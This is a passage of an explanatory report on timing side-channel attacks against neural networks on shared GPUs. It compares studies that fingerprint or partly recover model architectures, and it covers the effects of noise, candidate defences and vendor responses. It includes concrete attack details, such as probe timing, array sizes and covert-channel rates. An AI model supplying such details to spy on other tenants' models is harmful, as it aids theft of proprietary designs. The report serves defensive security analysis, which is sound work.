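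| 2 | GPUs linked by NVLink, with the victim training on several | Which of 18 programs was running, ten of them networks (F1 of 73% to 97%) |
| 3 | GPUs linked by NVLink, with the spy using the victim's cache | A relationship between cache misses and the size of one layer |
| 4 | Separate MIG instances on an A100 or A30 | The framework used for training |
| 5 | Separate GPUs with a shared memory controller | Nothing about the architecture |
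| 6 | Separate GPUs with different memory controllers | No measurable signal through main memory |

An undivided, time-sliced GPU would rank about level with the first row, since Kim and colleagues identified 20 image classifiers with an F1 score of 94.40%. The two experiments used different networks, so the small gap between the scores doesn't show which arrangement is safer. PCIe contention has no fixed place in the ranking because it depends heavily on how much data the victim transfers.

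The order also reflects what researchers have chosen to test. The cache attack over NVLink might rank higher if someone tried it on a list of complete networks. None of these studies has used timing from a separate GPU to identify a network that was answering requests entirely from its own GPU's memory.

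## How much of the layer structure is recovered?

Timing attacks that don't use performance counters have recovered very little of a network's structure. In most of them, the attacker picks the network from a list of 5 to 30 known workloads, then looks up its layers in a public description. In a few experiments, researchers have tried to estimate the structure itself. The most successful attempt recovered the order of a network's convolutional and pooling layers with an error rate of 2.5% to 17%, but not the layers' sizes or connections. *Leaky DNN* recovered more detail, but it relied on counters.

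### Why a name is easier to get than a list of layers

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 20 networks takes at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If the spy knows only that the network has 16 layers, each of one of five types, there are 5¹⁶ possible networks, or about 153 billion. Identifying one of them takes 16 × log₂ 5, or about 37 bits. If each layer could also have one of eight widths, the spy would need another three bits per layer, bringing the total to about 85 bits.

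Fingerprinting needs so few bits because the attacker only has to identify which model on a list is running, and the list already describes each model. Adding a model to the list also takes little time. Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second traces of each language model, or 15 minutes per model. At that rate, an attacker could record 1,000 models in about ten days, but recording all 153 billion 16-layer networks would take more than four million years.

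A classifier for structure recovery therefore has to learn how individual layers appear in the trace, or at least how a general feature such as depth affects the trace. A proper test uses networks that were not profiled.

### The width of one layer

Dutta and colleagues tried to find the number of neurons in a hidden layer by monitoring the L2 cache of a linked GPU. The victim trained a small network with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. The spy monitored 1,024 cache sets and counted how often the victim displaced the spy's data.

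The average number of misses was 5,653 with 64 neurons, 6,846 with 128, 8,744 with 256 and 10,197 with 512. The spy could also see from the trace that the training run had two epochs.

The researchers tried only these four widths, so the spy needed at most two bits of information to tell them apart. The researchers did not report an accuracy or test a width that was absent from profiling. Between 256 and 512 neurons, each extra neuron added about six misses, so a layer of 500 neurons would differ from one of 512 by less than 1% of the total misses. The published averages don't show whether the count was steady enough to detect such a small difference.

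The attacker also knew that the network had only one hidden layer. A second hidden layer would probably have increased the misses too, and the attacker could not have told from a single total which change caused the increase.

### The number of layers

Motta tried to estimate how many convolutional and pooling layers a network had. The system was the two-branch classifier that TEXAS used for fingerprinting, modified to return a number instead of a label. It estimated the total from windows of 256 readings rather than counting layers one by one.

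For training, Motta used traces of three ResNets, DenseNet-169, DenseNet-201 and MobileNet-V2, along with some mining and PaliGemma traces as examples with few convolutional layers. Even on held-out parts of these traces, the estimated number of convolutional layers was off by about 20 on average.

The test network, DenseNet-121, was not in the training data. It has 120 convolutional layers, and the estimates were off by an average of 27.9 layers. The most accurate group of traces, recorded while the network trained on a set of small images called CIFAR-10, gave an average estimate of 106.6 layers. Traces recorded during inference generally gave worse estimates.

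Guessing the average layer count of the training networks would have worked about as well. In their standard designs, the six convolutional networks used for training have about 95 convolutional layers on average, so a spy who knew that the victim was a convolutional network and always guessed 95 would miss DenseNet-121 by 25. A system trained in this way tends to guess near the average of its training examples when it gets little information from the signal, which may be why its estimates were too low.

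The pooling result is no more convincing. DenseNet-121 has five pooling layers, and the estimates were off by 1.6 layers on average. The two DenseNets in the training data also have five, so a system could have given the right answer just by recognising the family. Motta calls the experiment a proof of concept. It shows some relationship between the timings and depth, but not that the method can usefully measure the depth of an unfamiliar network.

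### The order of the layers

A more successful experiment used a chip in which the CPU and GPU share the same memory, as in phones and many small computers. Cieslewicz (2022), in *Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks on Shared Memory*, ran the victim's network on the GPU of an NVIDIA Xavier AGX and the spy on the CPU, so the spy did not need access to the GPU.

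The spy repeatedly copied a 13 MB array in memory and timed each copy. The CPU and GPU send their requests through the same memory controller, so the copy slowed down when the GPU used a lot of memory bandwidth. A small array would stay in the CPU's own caches and never compete with the GPU, while a very large one would take so long to copy that the spy would get too few readings. Cieslewicz found that the array needed to be at least about 8 MB and that there was little benefit in going beyond 12 MB.

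Cieslewicz adapted DeepSpeech2, a speech-recognition system, to identify layers from a timing trace instead of letters from a sound recording. This suits the problem because layers, like letters, follow each other in predictable ways. A pooling layer is more likely to be followed by a convolutional layer than by another pooling layer, just as "t" is more likely to be followed by "h" than by "z". The system could give four labels: load, convolution, pooling and save.

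Too few well-known networks exist to train such a system, so Cieslewicz generated 400 random ones from layer sizes and groupings common in VGG and ResNet. The victim processed eight images at a time, and the system received 150 traces of each network stacked together. Cieslewicz held out 20 of the random networks for testing and added four public ones.

The layer error rate is the number of additions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the length of the true one:

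| Test network | Layer error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 random networks | 2.5% |
| VGG-16 | 13.6% |
| VGG-19 | 8.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 17.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 10.0% |

The thesis's abstract gives an average of 5%, but the five figures in the table average about 10%. Counting all 24 networks equally lowers the average to about 4%, because the random networks did much better.

These errors can be as large as the difference between two public networks. The true sequence for VGG-16 has 22 entries, including the load and save steps, and the system left out three of them, an error of 13.6%. The sequence for VGG-19 also differs from the true VGG-16 sequence by three entries, because VGG-19 has an extra convolution in each of its last three groups.

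The method generalised to random networks absent from profiling, but their parts were familiar because they came from the same generator as the training networks, which was modelled on VGG and ResNet. A network with attention layers would be a much harder test, because the system had no label for them.

The recovered sequence also leaves out much of the architecture, such as the number of filters in each convolution. Cieslewicz suggests that memory bandwidth might reveal layer sizes but doesn't test this. ResNets have connections that skip layers, and other networks have parallel branches. The GPU runs the branches one after another, so the spy sees a single sequence and can't tell how the layers were connected.

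The laboratory set-up also helped the spy. Cieslewicz reserved two CPU cores for it, which an ordinary app normally cannot do, and modified the victim's program to signal when inference was running. The thesis describes the reserved cores as an optional improvement, but without the signal, a real spy would have to find the start of each inference in the trace.

### Why layers blur together

Many kernels are too short for a spy to time separately. If each kernel took 20 microseconds, a full 2.1 ms time slice could hold about 100 of them, but Kim and colleagues' probe would return only one number for the whole slice. Their timer has a resolution of half a microsecond, so it could distinguish at most about 4,200 slice lengths, or about 12 bits. Describing the order of the 100 kernels would take up to 100 bits, even if there were only two types of kernel.

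The attack on partitioned GPUs has a similar limit, because GPT-Neo 1.3B launches kernels slightly faster, on average, than the spy takes readings.

Whole layers may be easier to detect than individual kernels. GPT-Neo 1.3B took roughly 1.8 seconds to generate 31 tokens, or 58 ms per token. It has 24 layers, so each would take about 2.4 ms, long enough for 12 readings at one every 0.2 ms. Gu and colleagues did not try it, but a spy might be able to count 24 similar stretches in the readings for each token, even without separating the kernels inside them. The layer count could be valuable because the layers of a language model are often nearly identical, so a few numbers describe most of the design.

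On the Xavier chip, each reading took 0.7 ms on average. The convolutional layers of VGG-19 lasted 3.5 ms on average, so the spy could take about five readings of each. Pooling layers lasted only 0.29 ms, so almost every reading that included one also included part of a neighbouring layer. The system made more mistakes near the end of the network, where the layers were shorter.

### What repetition adds

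Repeated runs helped the Xavier attack detect such short layers. Each time the victim ran the network, the spy's readings started at slightly different points, so one reading might contain all of a pooling layer and another only half. Comparing many runs can reveal a change too short to show clearly in one. Cieslewicz found that the error rate was noticeably higher with fewer than ten different traces and fell little beyond about 25.

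Training repeats the network's computation far more than a single inference does, and averaging the readings over many batches reduces random variation. But if every reading combines the same group of kernels, averaging only gives a more precise total for that group. A time-slice attack would gain finer detail only if its slices began and ended at different points in the network from batch to batch.

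### Depth, width and normalisation

Adding layers usually makes the repeating pattern of a training run longer, because the GPU has more kernels to run for each batch. Making layers wider gives each kernel more work, which can lengthen the victim's turns on the GPU if they are shorter than their time slices. If the turns already fill their slices, the extra work takes additional turns, so the pattern gets longer instead.

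This may explain why extra filters lengthened the pattern in Wide ResNet-50-2 but not in ShuffleNet. ResNet-50 already nearly filled its slices, while ShuffleNet's lighter workload may have left room in its own.

A deep, narrow network and a shallow, wide one can look the same to a spy. Twenty kernels of 1 ms and ten kernels of 2 ms both need 20 ms of GPU time, or about ten full time slices. Fingerprinting can still tell the two networks apart if they differ in some other way, but recovering their structure requires determining which combination of depth and width produced the pattern.

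Batch normalisation is easier to notice during training, because its kernels produced a new range of readings for VGG-13. But this range doesn't show how many normalisation layers the network has or where they are.

Motta's results suggest that networks made from similar parts are the hardest to tell apart. The three DenseNets repeat the same kinds of blocks different numbers of times, and a short window of readings may not show the number of repetitions. The confusion between diffusion models and transformers was especially clear on the RTX 5070, where the F1 score was 0.70 for diffusion models, compared with 0.98 for recurrent networks. These mistakes are a problem for fingerprinting, but they suggest that the traces contain some information about layer types.

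### Compilers and batches

The kernels that run on the GPU may not match the layers in the network's design. Cieslewicz prepared the victim's networks with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for making trained networks run faster. TensorRT can fuse several layers into one kernel, and it chooses the fastest available kernel for each operation. The same network can therefore produce different traces when it is prepared with different software.

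A compiler can remove some layers completely. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies and shifts its inputs by fixed amounts, so the compiler can fold these steps into the weights of the preceding convolution. VGG-13 and its version with batch normalisation could then run exactly the same kernels. A spy could tell them apart during training but not during inference.

The layer sequences treated as correct when scoring the Xavier experiment don't match the networks' public designs. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional, 5 pooling and 3 fully connected layers, but its sequence in the experiment has 14 convolutional and 6 pooling layers and no fully connected ones. The thesis doesn't explain the difference. The sequence may describe the network after TensorRT had changed it. If so, a perfect score would not mean that the spy had recovered the original design.

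An unknown batch size also makes a layer's size ambiguous. A fully connected layer needs as many multiplications for a batch of 32 as a layer with half as many outputs needs for a batch of 64. Running time alone might not distinguish them, but a probe that measures memory traffic might help, because the smaller layer has half as many weights. Cieslewicz kept the batch size at eight, and Gu and colleagues also assumed a fixed size, such as one, but a busy server may change its batch size from moment to moment.

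### Is naming a public model enough?

Many attackers may not need to recover the structure. If a company has built its product on a public model, identifying that model gives the attacker every layer and its size. The attacker can often download the original weights too, and use them to prepare inputs that might fool the company's version. Gu and colleagues point out that knowing the model also lets an attacker look for weaknesses specific to it.

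This is a strong argument for taking fingerprinting seriously. It is less clear how often the argument applies, because none of these experiments measured how many deployed systems use a public model without changing its architecture.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, usually changes the weights but not the layers. The language models that Gu and colleagues tested include Qwen3-0.6B and a version of it fine-tuned for French, Luth-0.6B-Instruct. The two have the same architecture, so any difference in their traces would have to come from something else, such as answer length or how each model was run. The published averages don't show how often the classifier confused the two, though such confusion would not matter to an attacker who only wants the architecture.

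If the company has removed or widened some layers, the closest public model might still be a useful starting point. But the attacker would not know which layers had changed, and Kim and colleagues did not test their classifier on modified networks. Fingerprinting is least useful against an unpublished design, because the attacker can't profile it.

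## How do noise, other workloads and slower probing affect accuracy?

Other programs on the GPU make the time-slice attack less accurate, and the size of the drop depends mainly on whether the spy profiled under the same load. Kim and colleagues measured an F1 score of 95.75% on an otherwise idle GPU. With one to three background programs running, the average score was 85.87% when the load was the same as in profiling and 67.67% when it was different. There is less evidence for the other attacks.

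### Background programs on a time-sliced GPU

The test used an RTX 4090 and the same 20 image classifiers as the main experiment. To create noise, Kim and colleagues ran one, two or three copies of Gaussian, a program from the Rodinia collection that solves systems of linear equations. The victim trained on the same images as in profiling. Reusing the images probably made little difference, since new images had lowered the score on this GPU by only 1.3 percentage points.

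The table gives the F1 score for each combination of loads:

| Copies during profiling | 1 during attack | 2 during attack | 3 during attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.99% | 75.39% | 50.16% |
| 2 | 69.47% | 82.82% | 70.84% |
| 3 | 61.88% | 78.28% | 87.82% |

When the loads matched, the attack did about as well with three copies as with one. The average score was 73.5% when the loads differed by one copy and 56.0% when they differed by two. The worst result, 50.16%, is about ten times the 5% expected from guessing among 20 networks.

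The paper's abstract gives a score of 73.74% under noise. This is the average of all nine results, six of which are mismatches, so a different mix of tests would change it.

Kim and colleagues did not test a classifier trained without background programs on a victim running alongside such programs, so the table omits this case. It is important because an attacker who profiled the networks on a private machine would probably do so with nothing else running, then use the classifier on a busy GPU.

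### Why a mismatch hurts more than the load itself

The probe measures the time between two of its own turns, but not which program used that time. If a background program also gets a turn, the reading includes that program's work and the switching overhead.

Suppose each background program takes turns of 0.1 ms, with 0.2 ms of overhead per turn. A victim's turn of 0.5 ms then gives a reading of 2.5 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 3.5 ms with one background program, and 4.1 ms with three. A classifier trained with one background program would mistake the 4.1 ms reading for a victim's turn of 1.1 ms, although the victim is doing the same work in both cases.

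If the load is the same in both phases, the classifier can learn the longer readings as part of each network's pattern. The readings still vary randomly, because a background program doesn't always have work waiting. This variation may account for most of the 10 points that the attack lost under matched loads.

Background programs may also lengthen victim turns that would otherwise have ended early, because the victim's CPU program can queue more kernels during a longer wait. Kim and colleagues did not separate these effects.

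The background programs also seem to have been fairly light. The researchers discarded readings above 5.3 ms as outliers, but these made up only about 0.08% of the total. If the victim and one background program both used full slices, the probe would take about 2.5 + 2 × 2.3 = 7.1 ms, so Gaussian must have taken short turns or often had no work ready. A second network in training could use the GPU much more heavily, and the same filter might then discard a large part of the trace.

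### Can the spy find out how busy the GPU is?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that filtering outliers is not enough when the load changes. They say an attacker can estimate the load with nvidia-smi, which reports the number of active processes and the GPU's utilisation, and adapt to it.

GPU utilisation would help very little, because it will be close to 100% when a network is training and the spy is probing, no matter how many other programs are running.

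The process count is more useful, and it would have been enough in this experiment because every background program was the same. But on a real server, one process might be idle while another fills every slice. Inside a container, nvidia-smi often doesn't list other containers' processes. The load can also change during a trace.

Even with a reliable estimate of the load, the attacker would need a classifier trained for it. Profiling 20 networks under three loads takes three times as much recording as profiling them under one, and covering different kinds of background program would take more. Training a single classifier on traces from many loads might be easier. Kim and colleagues tested neither approach, so their reply is plausible for a workstation with a few predictable users but unproven for a busy server. The results suggest a score of about 86% if the method in their reply worked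 perfectly.

### Noise from other MIG instances

Gu and colleagues added noise to a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to send a message, but not to their fingerprinting test. The sender launched kernels to send a 1 and did nothing to send a 0, while the receiver timed its own memory reads.

They measured the channel's capacity, which allows for errors:

capacity = raw rate × (1 − H(e)),

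where e is the share of bits received wrongly and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). At a raw rate of 2 kbit/s with 10% errors, for example, H(e) is about 0.47 and the capacity is about 1.06 kbit/s. With 50% errors, the receiver is only guessing and the capacity is zero.

Without other programs, the highest capacity was 1.57 kbit/s. The table shows what happened when other programs were also launching kernels:

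| Other programs | 1,000 launches per second | 2,000 launches per second | 3,000 launches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.30 kbit/s | 1.05 kbit/s | 0.97 kbit/s |
| Two | 0.93 kbit/s | 0.87 kbit/s | 0.77 kbit/s |

The capacity fell because any program's launches can slow the spy's reads, and the spy can't identify which program's launches caused a delay. In the noisiest test, the capacity fell by about half.

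The capacity figures can't be converted into an accuracy for fingerprinting, so the F1 score for identifying language models may not also fall by half. A covert sender can transmit more slowly or repeat itself when the channel is noisy, but a victim does neither. The classifier, though, has three seconds of readings to work with and may tolerate some errors.

One more language model in a third instance might cause as much interference as the programs in the noisiest test. GPT-Neo 1.3B averaged at least 6,300 launches per second, about as many as two programs making 3,000 each. An H100 can have seven instances, but Gu and colleagues consider fewer, larger ones more realistic because with seven, each would have very little memory.

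### Batch size

Gu and colleagues also assume that the victim processes a fixed number of requests at a time, such as one. They argue that people are most likely to use MIG for personal or lightly loaded inference, while services with many users need larger batches and more hardware. The assumption seems reasonable for a small private deployment, but it excludes many commercial services.

The assumption matters most when the spy measures the length of an answer. If a model processes four prompts together, their answers may end after 20, 50, 90 and 200 tokens. The launch pattern changes each time an answer ends, so the spy might recover all four lengths, but it could not reliably match them to the prompts.

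Batch size could also affect fingerprinting, because kernels run longer on larger batches, which would spread out the launches that the classifier relies on. An attacker could profile every model at several batch sizes, but Gu and colleagues don't report how well this would work.

### Moving to a different GPU

Motta retrained the TEXAS classifiers for each GPU. The category scores above 0.90 therefore show that an attacker can repeat the method on different hardware, but they don't show whether a classifier trained on one GPU works on another.

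Motta states that a classifier trained on an RTX 4070 can't be used directly on a different GPU model, because the timings depend on the hardware, but doesn't measure how much accuracy would drop. The drop might be smaller than this suggests, because TEXAS normalises each window of readings, so a GPU that was faster by a constant factor would produce the same input to the classifier. But GPUs also differ in their cache sizes and memory systems, which could change the pattern within a window.

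Scores also varied between GPUs after retraining. The F1 score for telling two types of recurrent network apart was 0.96 on the RTX 4070, 0.93 on the RTX 3050 and 0.89 on the RTX 5070. For DenseNet and MobileNet, the scores were 0.93, 0.82 and 0.93, in the same order. The hardware may not be the only cause, because the RTX 4070 was in a Windows desktop and the other two were in a Linux server.

A spy on a shared server could avoid mismatched loads by profiling on the server itself, since an ordinary user can run public networks there alongside the probe. For the MIG attack, the spy would need a second instance on the same GPU to stand in for the victim. Recording as many traces as Gu and colleagues did for their 20 models would take five hours. Other users' programs might change during that time, and the loads would again be mismatched.

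### When the main-memory attack fails

The attack by Song and colleagues estimates the length of a language model's answers from delays in main memory. They tried it on nine fresh victim processes, three for each of their three larger models, and it completed on six. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

The failures happened when the spy tried to separate one request from the next. The spy records a continuous trace, and its detector looks for periods when reads are slower than their recent idle level. This level drifted during some long runs, so the detector missed requests. In other runs, the detector split single answers into several pieces. Song and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the detector matched fewer than half of the requests or reported more than twice as many requests as there were.

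Busy servers would make this step harder. The detector worked well when requests were at least a couple of seconds apart, but it merged them when the gap was a second or less. When the model handled two requests at once, the detector found only two periods of activity across 60 requests.

Drift can also make test results look too good. To test whether the spy could tell when a model was active, Song and colleagues set the detector's threshold on the first ten requests and tested it on the last ten. The average of its accuracy on active periods and its accuracy on idle periods was 0.885. When they mixed earlier and later requests in both sets, this score rose to 0.956. Studies that split traces from a single recording campaign into training and test sets may also report inflated scores, depending on how much each signal drifts.

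Extra load sometimes helps this attack. On an otherwise idle machine, the spy detected none of 30 periods of activity until the attacker added memory traffic, which amplified the delays caused by the victim. It then detected all of them. An operator could notice the resources this added traffic uses.

### What slower probing costs and saves

On a time-sliced GPU, every reading takes time away from the victim. The victim gets about two turns for every 2.5 ms probe. If the victim's turns last 0.5 ms, it does 1 ms of work in every 3.5 ms and takes 3.5 times as long as it would alone. With full turns of 2.1 ms, it takes about 1.6 times as long. These estimates are rough because switching overhead makes the slowdown worse, while a victim that queues more work as it waits may be slowed less.

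*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reused the time-slice probe on an A100 for a two-way choice. Continuous probing was 97.92% accurate but slowed the victim by a factor of 4.71. Pausing for 5 ms between probes reduced the slowdown to a factor of 1.52 and the accuracy to 58.33%. A probe in a sibling MIG instance detected nothing.

The trade-off could be less severe for a network in training, because the pattern repeats and a slow probe might still sample all of it over many batches. However, the classifier would have to learn from readings much further apart, and Kim and colleagues did not test a slower probe.

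A spy in a separate MIG instance probably slows the victim much less, because it runs on its own SMs. It may also be able to take fewer readings. Gu and colleagues reduced the number of readings to a fifth before classifying them. If they simply dropped the rest, a probe five times slower would have produced the same trace. If they averaged the readings instead, the extra ones helped to reduce noise.

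The victim can also slow the probe. In a covert-channel test by Song and colleagues, heavy traffic from the sender cut the spy's readings from about 800 per second to about 340. At 20 bits per second, the spy got about 17 readings per bit, and three repeat transmissions had error rates of 1% to 2%. At 100 bits per second, it got about three readings per bit, and the error rate rose to about 9%.

### Conditions that these experiments leave out

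Kim, Gu, Motta, Song and their colleagues tested their fingerprinting attacks alongside at most three copies of one benchmark program. Song and colleagues checked that no unrelated GPU jobs were running during any of their tests. None of the four studies measured how well a spy could identify a network on a GPU with many users running different programs.

They also did not test fingerprinting under continuous batching, in which a server adds a new request to the batch as soon as another finishes. The batch size can then change from one token to the next, and the server processes new prompts while still generating answers to earlier ones. The unsuccessful vLLM test by Song and colleagues comes closest, because vLLM uses continuous batching and one configuration had a batch of 48. But the spy in that test measured delays in main memory, so the result is only weak evidence about a spy on the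 same GPU.

All the fingerprinting scores also come from victims on the candidate list. Motta expects TEXAS to mislabel an unfamiliar type of workload instead of marking it as unknown, but didn't measure how often this happens. A useful test would include unlisted networks and count how often the classifier confidently identified them as listed ones.

Gu and colleagues tested several drivers and CUDA versions from 12.0 to 12.8, which made no difference to their findings. Kim and colleagues used a different driver and CUDA version on each of their GPUs, with drivers dating from 2021 to 2025. Software updates did not remove the delays in either study. But neither group reports training a classifier with one version and testing it on a victim using another. An update to PyTorch or one of NVIDIA's libraries could still change the trace enough to make an older classifier misidentify the network.

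## Which defences work when the signal is timing?

The defence with the best support is to keep the spy and the victim on separate hardware. Researchers suggested most of the others in papers describing the attacks, but did not test these defences. The main exception is Song and colleagues, who measured two defences for the channel through main memory and report that their spy could only guess when either was in place.

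### Why clocks are hard to take away

NVIDIA could block ordinary users from the performance counters because most programs don't need them. Clocks are harder to block because far more programs need them, and an attacker who loses access to one clock can look for another.

Kim and colleagues say that restricting CUDA's event timers, or making them less precise, would weaken their attack, but they warn that other timing methods could get around these limits. For instance, the CPU part of the spy's program can record the time before it launches the probe and after the probe finishes. This measurement would include the probe's wait for its first turn, so it would be noisier than an event time. But an operator can't remove the CPU's clock without breaking ordinary software.

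Motta proposes reserving the GPU's cycle counter for administrators. Intel processors have a setting that does this for their own cycle counter, but CUDA has no equivalent. The change would stop TEXAS in its published form but leave the GPU's global timer available.

Making clocks coarser is less drastic, but a spy can recover much of the lost precision by averaging repeated measurements. Suppose a clock advances once every millisecond and the probe takes 3.2 ms. Depending on when the probe starts, the measured time is 3 ms in about 80% of runs and 4 ms in about 20%, and the average is 3.2 ms. A network in training repeats its pattern for every batch, so a spy that could line up the repetitions would have plenty of readings to average. Coarser clocks would also prevent programmers from timing a single short kernel.

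Very small delays can also add up to a measurable one. In the attack on partitioned GPUs, each of the spy's reads is only about 11 cycles slower than usual, or 5.5 ns at 2 GHz. A clock with a resolution of 1 µs is too coarse to show this delay in a single read, but 250 reads in a row, which take about 0.2 ms, would finish about 1.4 µs late. Gu and colleagues did not test a coarser clock, so it is unclear how much accuracy their spy would lose with one.

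Some attacks need no clock. The cache attack by Zhang and colleagues used an instruction that discards cached data. *Memory DisOrder* (Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead exploited the way processors often carry out memory operations out of order, and do so more when other programs are busy. By observing how often its own operations were reordered, a spy could identify network architectures from a fixed list on several CPUs and an Apple M3 GPU. The covert channel on the M3 was slow, carrying at most 16 bits per second at 95% accuracy, but a spy would have plenty of time during a long training run.

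### Changing how programs take turns

The time-slice attack would fail if every turn lasted equally long. Kim and colleagues suggest arranging this with NVIDIA's GPU Operator, a plugin for the container manager Kubernetes, by dividing the GPU into units called replicas and giving every program the same number. They did not test this, and it may not work, because the default scheduler already caps every program's turn at the same length and the victim's turns still vary below that cap. To hide the variation, the scheduler would have to leave the GPU idle until each slice ended. A program with 0.5 ms of work ready would waste about three-quarters of its slice.

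Even exactly equal time slices would not stop every attack on a shared GPU, because a probe could still detect what the victim had done to the L2 cache during its turn. TEXAS may work this way.

Another proposal is to change the upper limit while programs are running. NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles, DRIVE OS, already allows three different limits depending on a program's priority. If the limit rose from 2 ms to 5 ms, a 2.5 ms probe would fit into one turn and record nothing about the victim.

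Changing the time-slice limit once would give little protection, because the spy could measure the new limit. Kim and colleagues' measurements in 0.5 ms steps add up to only about 15 seconds of probing. The scheduler would therefore have to change the limit often, and every setting has a drawback. If each switch takes 0.2 ms, programs that fill their slices lose about 9% of GPU time at a limit of 2 ms and 17% at 1 ms. Longer slices waste less time but make other programs wait longer for their turns.

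Liu and colleagues propose limiting how much of the GPU each virtual machine can use. In their experiment, the GoogLeNet models were much more demanding than the others, and a limit would reduce this difference. If three networks normally used 30%, 50% and 90% of a GPU, a 50% limit would make the last two look alike on average, but the first would still stand out. The networks might also still differ in the order of their light and heavy work. Demanding networks would run more slowly, even when the rest of the GPU was idle.

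As another defence, Motta suggests adding random delays to the texture and copy operations that TEXAS measures, through either the driver or the hardware. Averaging n readings reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so ten times as much noise would force the spy to collect 100 times as many readings. Motta expects hardware delays to be harder to average out than driver delays, but it isn't clear why, since averaging works on any delay that is unrelated to the victim. The delays would also slow every legitimate program that uses the same operations.

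### Giving tenants separate hardware

Kim and colleagues recommend MIG as a defence against time-slice probes, and the test by Fu and colleagues on an A100 supports this recommendation. The operator must also keep the spy out of the victim's instance. On Hopper GPUs, a spy can still observe kernel launches under MIG, so MIG does not prevent identification.

MIG is available only on certain data-centre GPUs, a busy instance can't use an idle one's resources, and small instances have too little memory for many language models.

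Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes all the channels that depend on sharing the chip, but it leaves hardware idle. One object-detection network, for example, used only 40% of its GPU's SMs on average. The operator still has to prevent other tenants from reserving memory on that GPU over NVLink, and traffic on NVLink or in main memory can still leak information.

Containers and virtual machines are not a substitute for separate hardware, although Motta suggests that either might weaken TEXAS. Liu and colleagues identified networks across virtual machines, and Song and colleagues' main-memory probe worked from inside a Docker container. The probe also detected the victim almost as well from a different Unix account as from the same one.

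AMD has an optional mode that prevents processes from running in parallel on a GPU and clears registers between them. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company created it after researchers found that one program could read data another had left behind. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* says the performance impact depends on how many processes would otherwise have run in parallel. The mode should prevent direct contention between kernels, but programs would have to take turns, and a time-slice probe measures those turns.

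### Protecting main memory

Placing tenants on separate memory controllers is the most convincing tested defence because it cut the spy's delay from 336 ns to 0.3 ns. Song and colleagues made 40 pairs of measurements in each arrangement, and the two sets of results did not overlap.

The operator needs a server with more than one controller and has to check which GPUs and memory belong to each. The server in this test had six GPUs but only two controllers, so it could separate only two groups of tenants. Programs that have to use memory on the other controller may run more slowly. Song and colleagues did not measure these drawbacks.

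They also tested footprint flattening, in which the victim spreads its memory traffic over a region of constant size. Without it, the spy could tell whether the victim was using a small region or a large one. The researchers made the smaller region look more like the larger one by adding extra traffic, and let the spy retrain its classifier on the disguised traffic:

| Size of the added region | Spy's accuracy |
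|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| 64 MiB | 70% |
| 256 MiB | 47% |

The spy scored 49% in a control test where the two cases were identical, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only about 33 trials per condition, an accuracy of up to 56% is still plausible with the largest region.

This experiment hid the size of a memory region, which is not the same as hiding a network or the length of its answers. The attack on language models measures how long the victim is active, and a larger region makes that activity easier to detect. To hide the length of an answer, the victim would probably have to keep producing the extra traffic between requests. It would also have to keep the traffic rate constant, because the rate affects the delay. Song and colleagues did not measure how much the extra traffic slows the system or how much energy it uses, and they do not claim that either effect is small.

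They suggest larger memory pages as an alternative with less overhead, because the IOMMU would need fewer address translations. In an earlier test, larger pages made no difference to the signal, but the researchers could not confirm that the IOMMU was using them. Turning off address translation would be a poor defence, because the IOMMU also stops a GPU from accessing memory it shouldn't.

### Changing the victim's program

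A victim on a partitioned GPU can try to hide its kernel launches. Gu and colleagues suggest running a second program that issues memory barriers at random, so that the spy can't tell which delays come from the network. This program needs its own instance, which the victim would have to pay for. The network could issue the barriers itself, but they would slow its own memory operations far more than those in neighbouring instances.

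The researchers did not test this defence. But in their noise experiment, other programs' launches cut the covert channel's capacity by at most half, which suggests that moderate noise would make the attack harder without stopping it.

The victim could also combine its work into fewer, longer kernels, which would give the spy fewer launches to detect. Programmers have already proposed this to make networks run faster, but it takes a lot of work, especially for networks that use closed-source libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, which rely on short kernels. Longer kernels might also help against a time-slice probe, because more of the victim's turns would last the full 2 ms. But the number of turns before the pattern repeats could still identify the network, as it seems to have done for some of the ResNets.

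Obfuscating a network's execution, for example with dummy layers, could disguise the network further, but none of these studies tested that against a timing attack.

### Detecting the spy

Existing detectors for side-channel attacks often look for unusual numbers of cache misses or other hardware events. Kim and colleagues expect them to miss a time-slice probe, because an empty loop on one thread causes very few such events.

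The probe behaves unusually in other ways. It launches the same short kernel thousands of times, uses almost none of the GPU's resources, and noticeably slows the victim. Liu and colleagues suggest that the software managing the virtual machines could look for repeated launches, then change the schedule or move the suspect to another machine. Motta writes that an attentive administrator might also notice the long-running TEXAS probe.

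None of the three studies built a detector, so it is unknown how accurate one would be or how many false alarms it would raise. Benchmarks and monitoring tools can also launch the same kernel repeatedly, and a spy could vary its probe to look less regular. Watching for slowdowns would miss an attack that doesn't cause one. When Song and colleagues ran their probe beside a language model on another GPU, the model generated 3.06 tokens per second with or without the probe.

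### How the companies responded

NVIDIA told Kim and colleagues that these attacks are difficult to eliminate without significantly reducing performance. For highly sensitive work, it recommended MIG or its confidential computing feature. Without MIG, confidential computing requires at least one whole GPU for each protected virtual machine, so it would prevent these attacks mainly because the GPU would no longer be shared.

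Gu and colleagues reported their attack on MIG in June 2025. NVIDIA asked them to delay publication for three months and lifted the embargo in October. It gave them no details of any plan to fix Hopper GPUs and pointed to the stronger isolation in Blackwell.

Gu and colleagues also contacted AMD, whose MI300X can be partitioned in a similar way. AMD investigated and said it would publish a brief advising customers to follow established practices. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that in February AMD issued an advisory on timing attacks against NVIDIA products and said its own GPUs are not affected. This may be the promised brief, although the article doesn't name the research. The researchers had no AMD GPU to test.

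AMD's response to the clockless attack was also mostly advice. CyberInsider's *AMD chips exposed to new memory disorder side channel attack* reports that AMD told developers to avoid code whose running time or memory accesses depend on secret data. This advice is practical to follow for a short encryption routine but much harder for a neural network, where the secret is the architecture itself.

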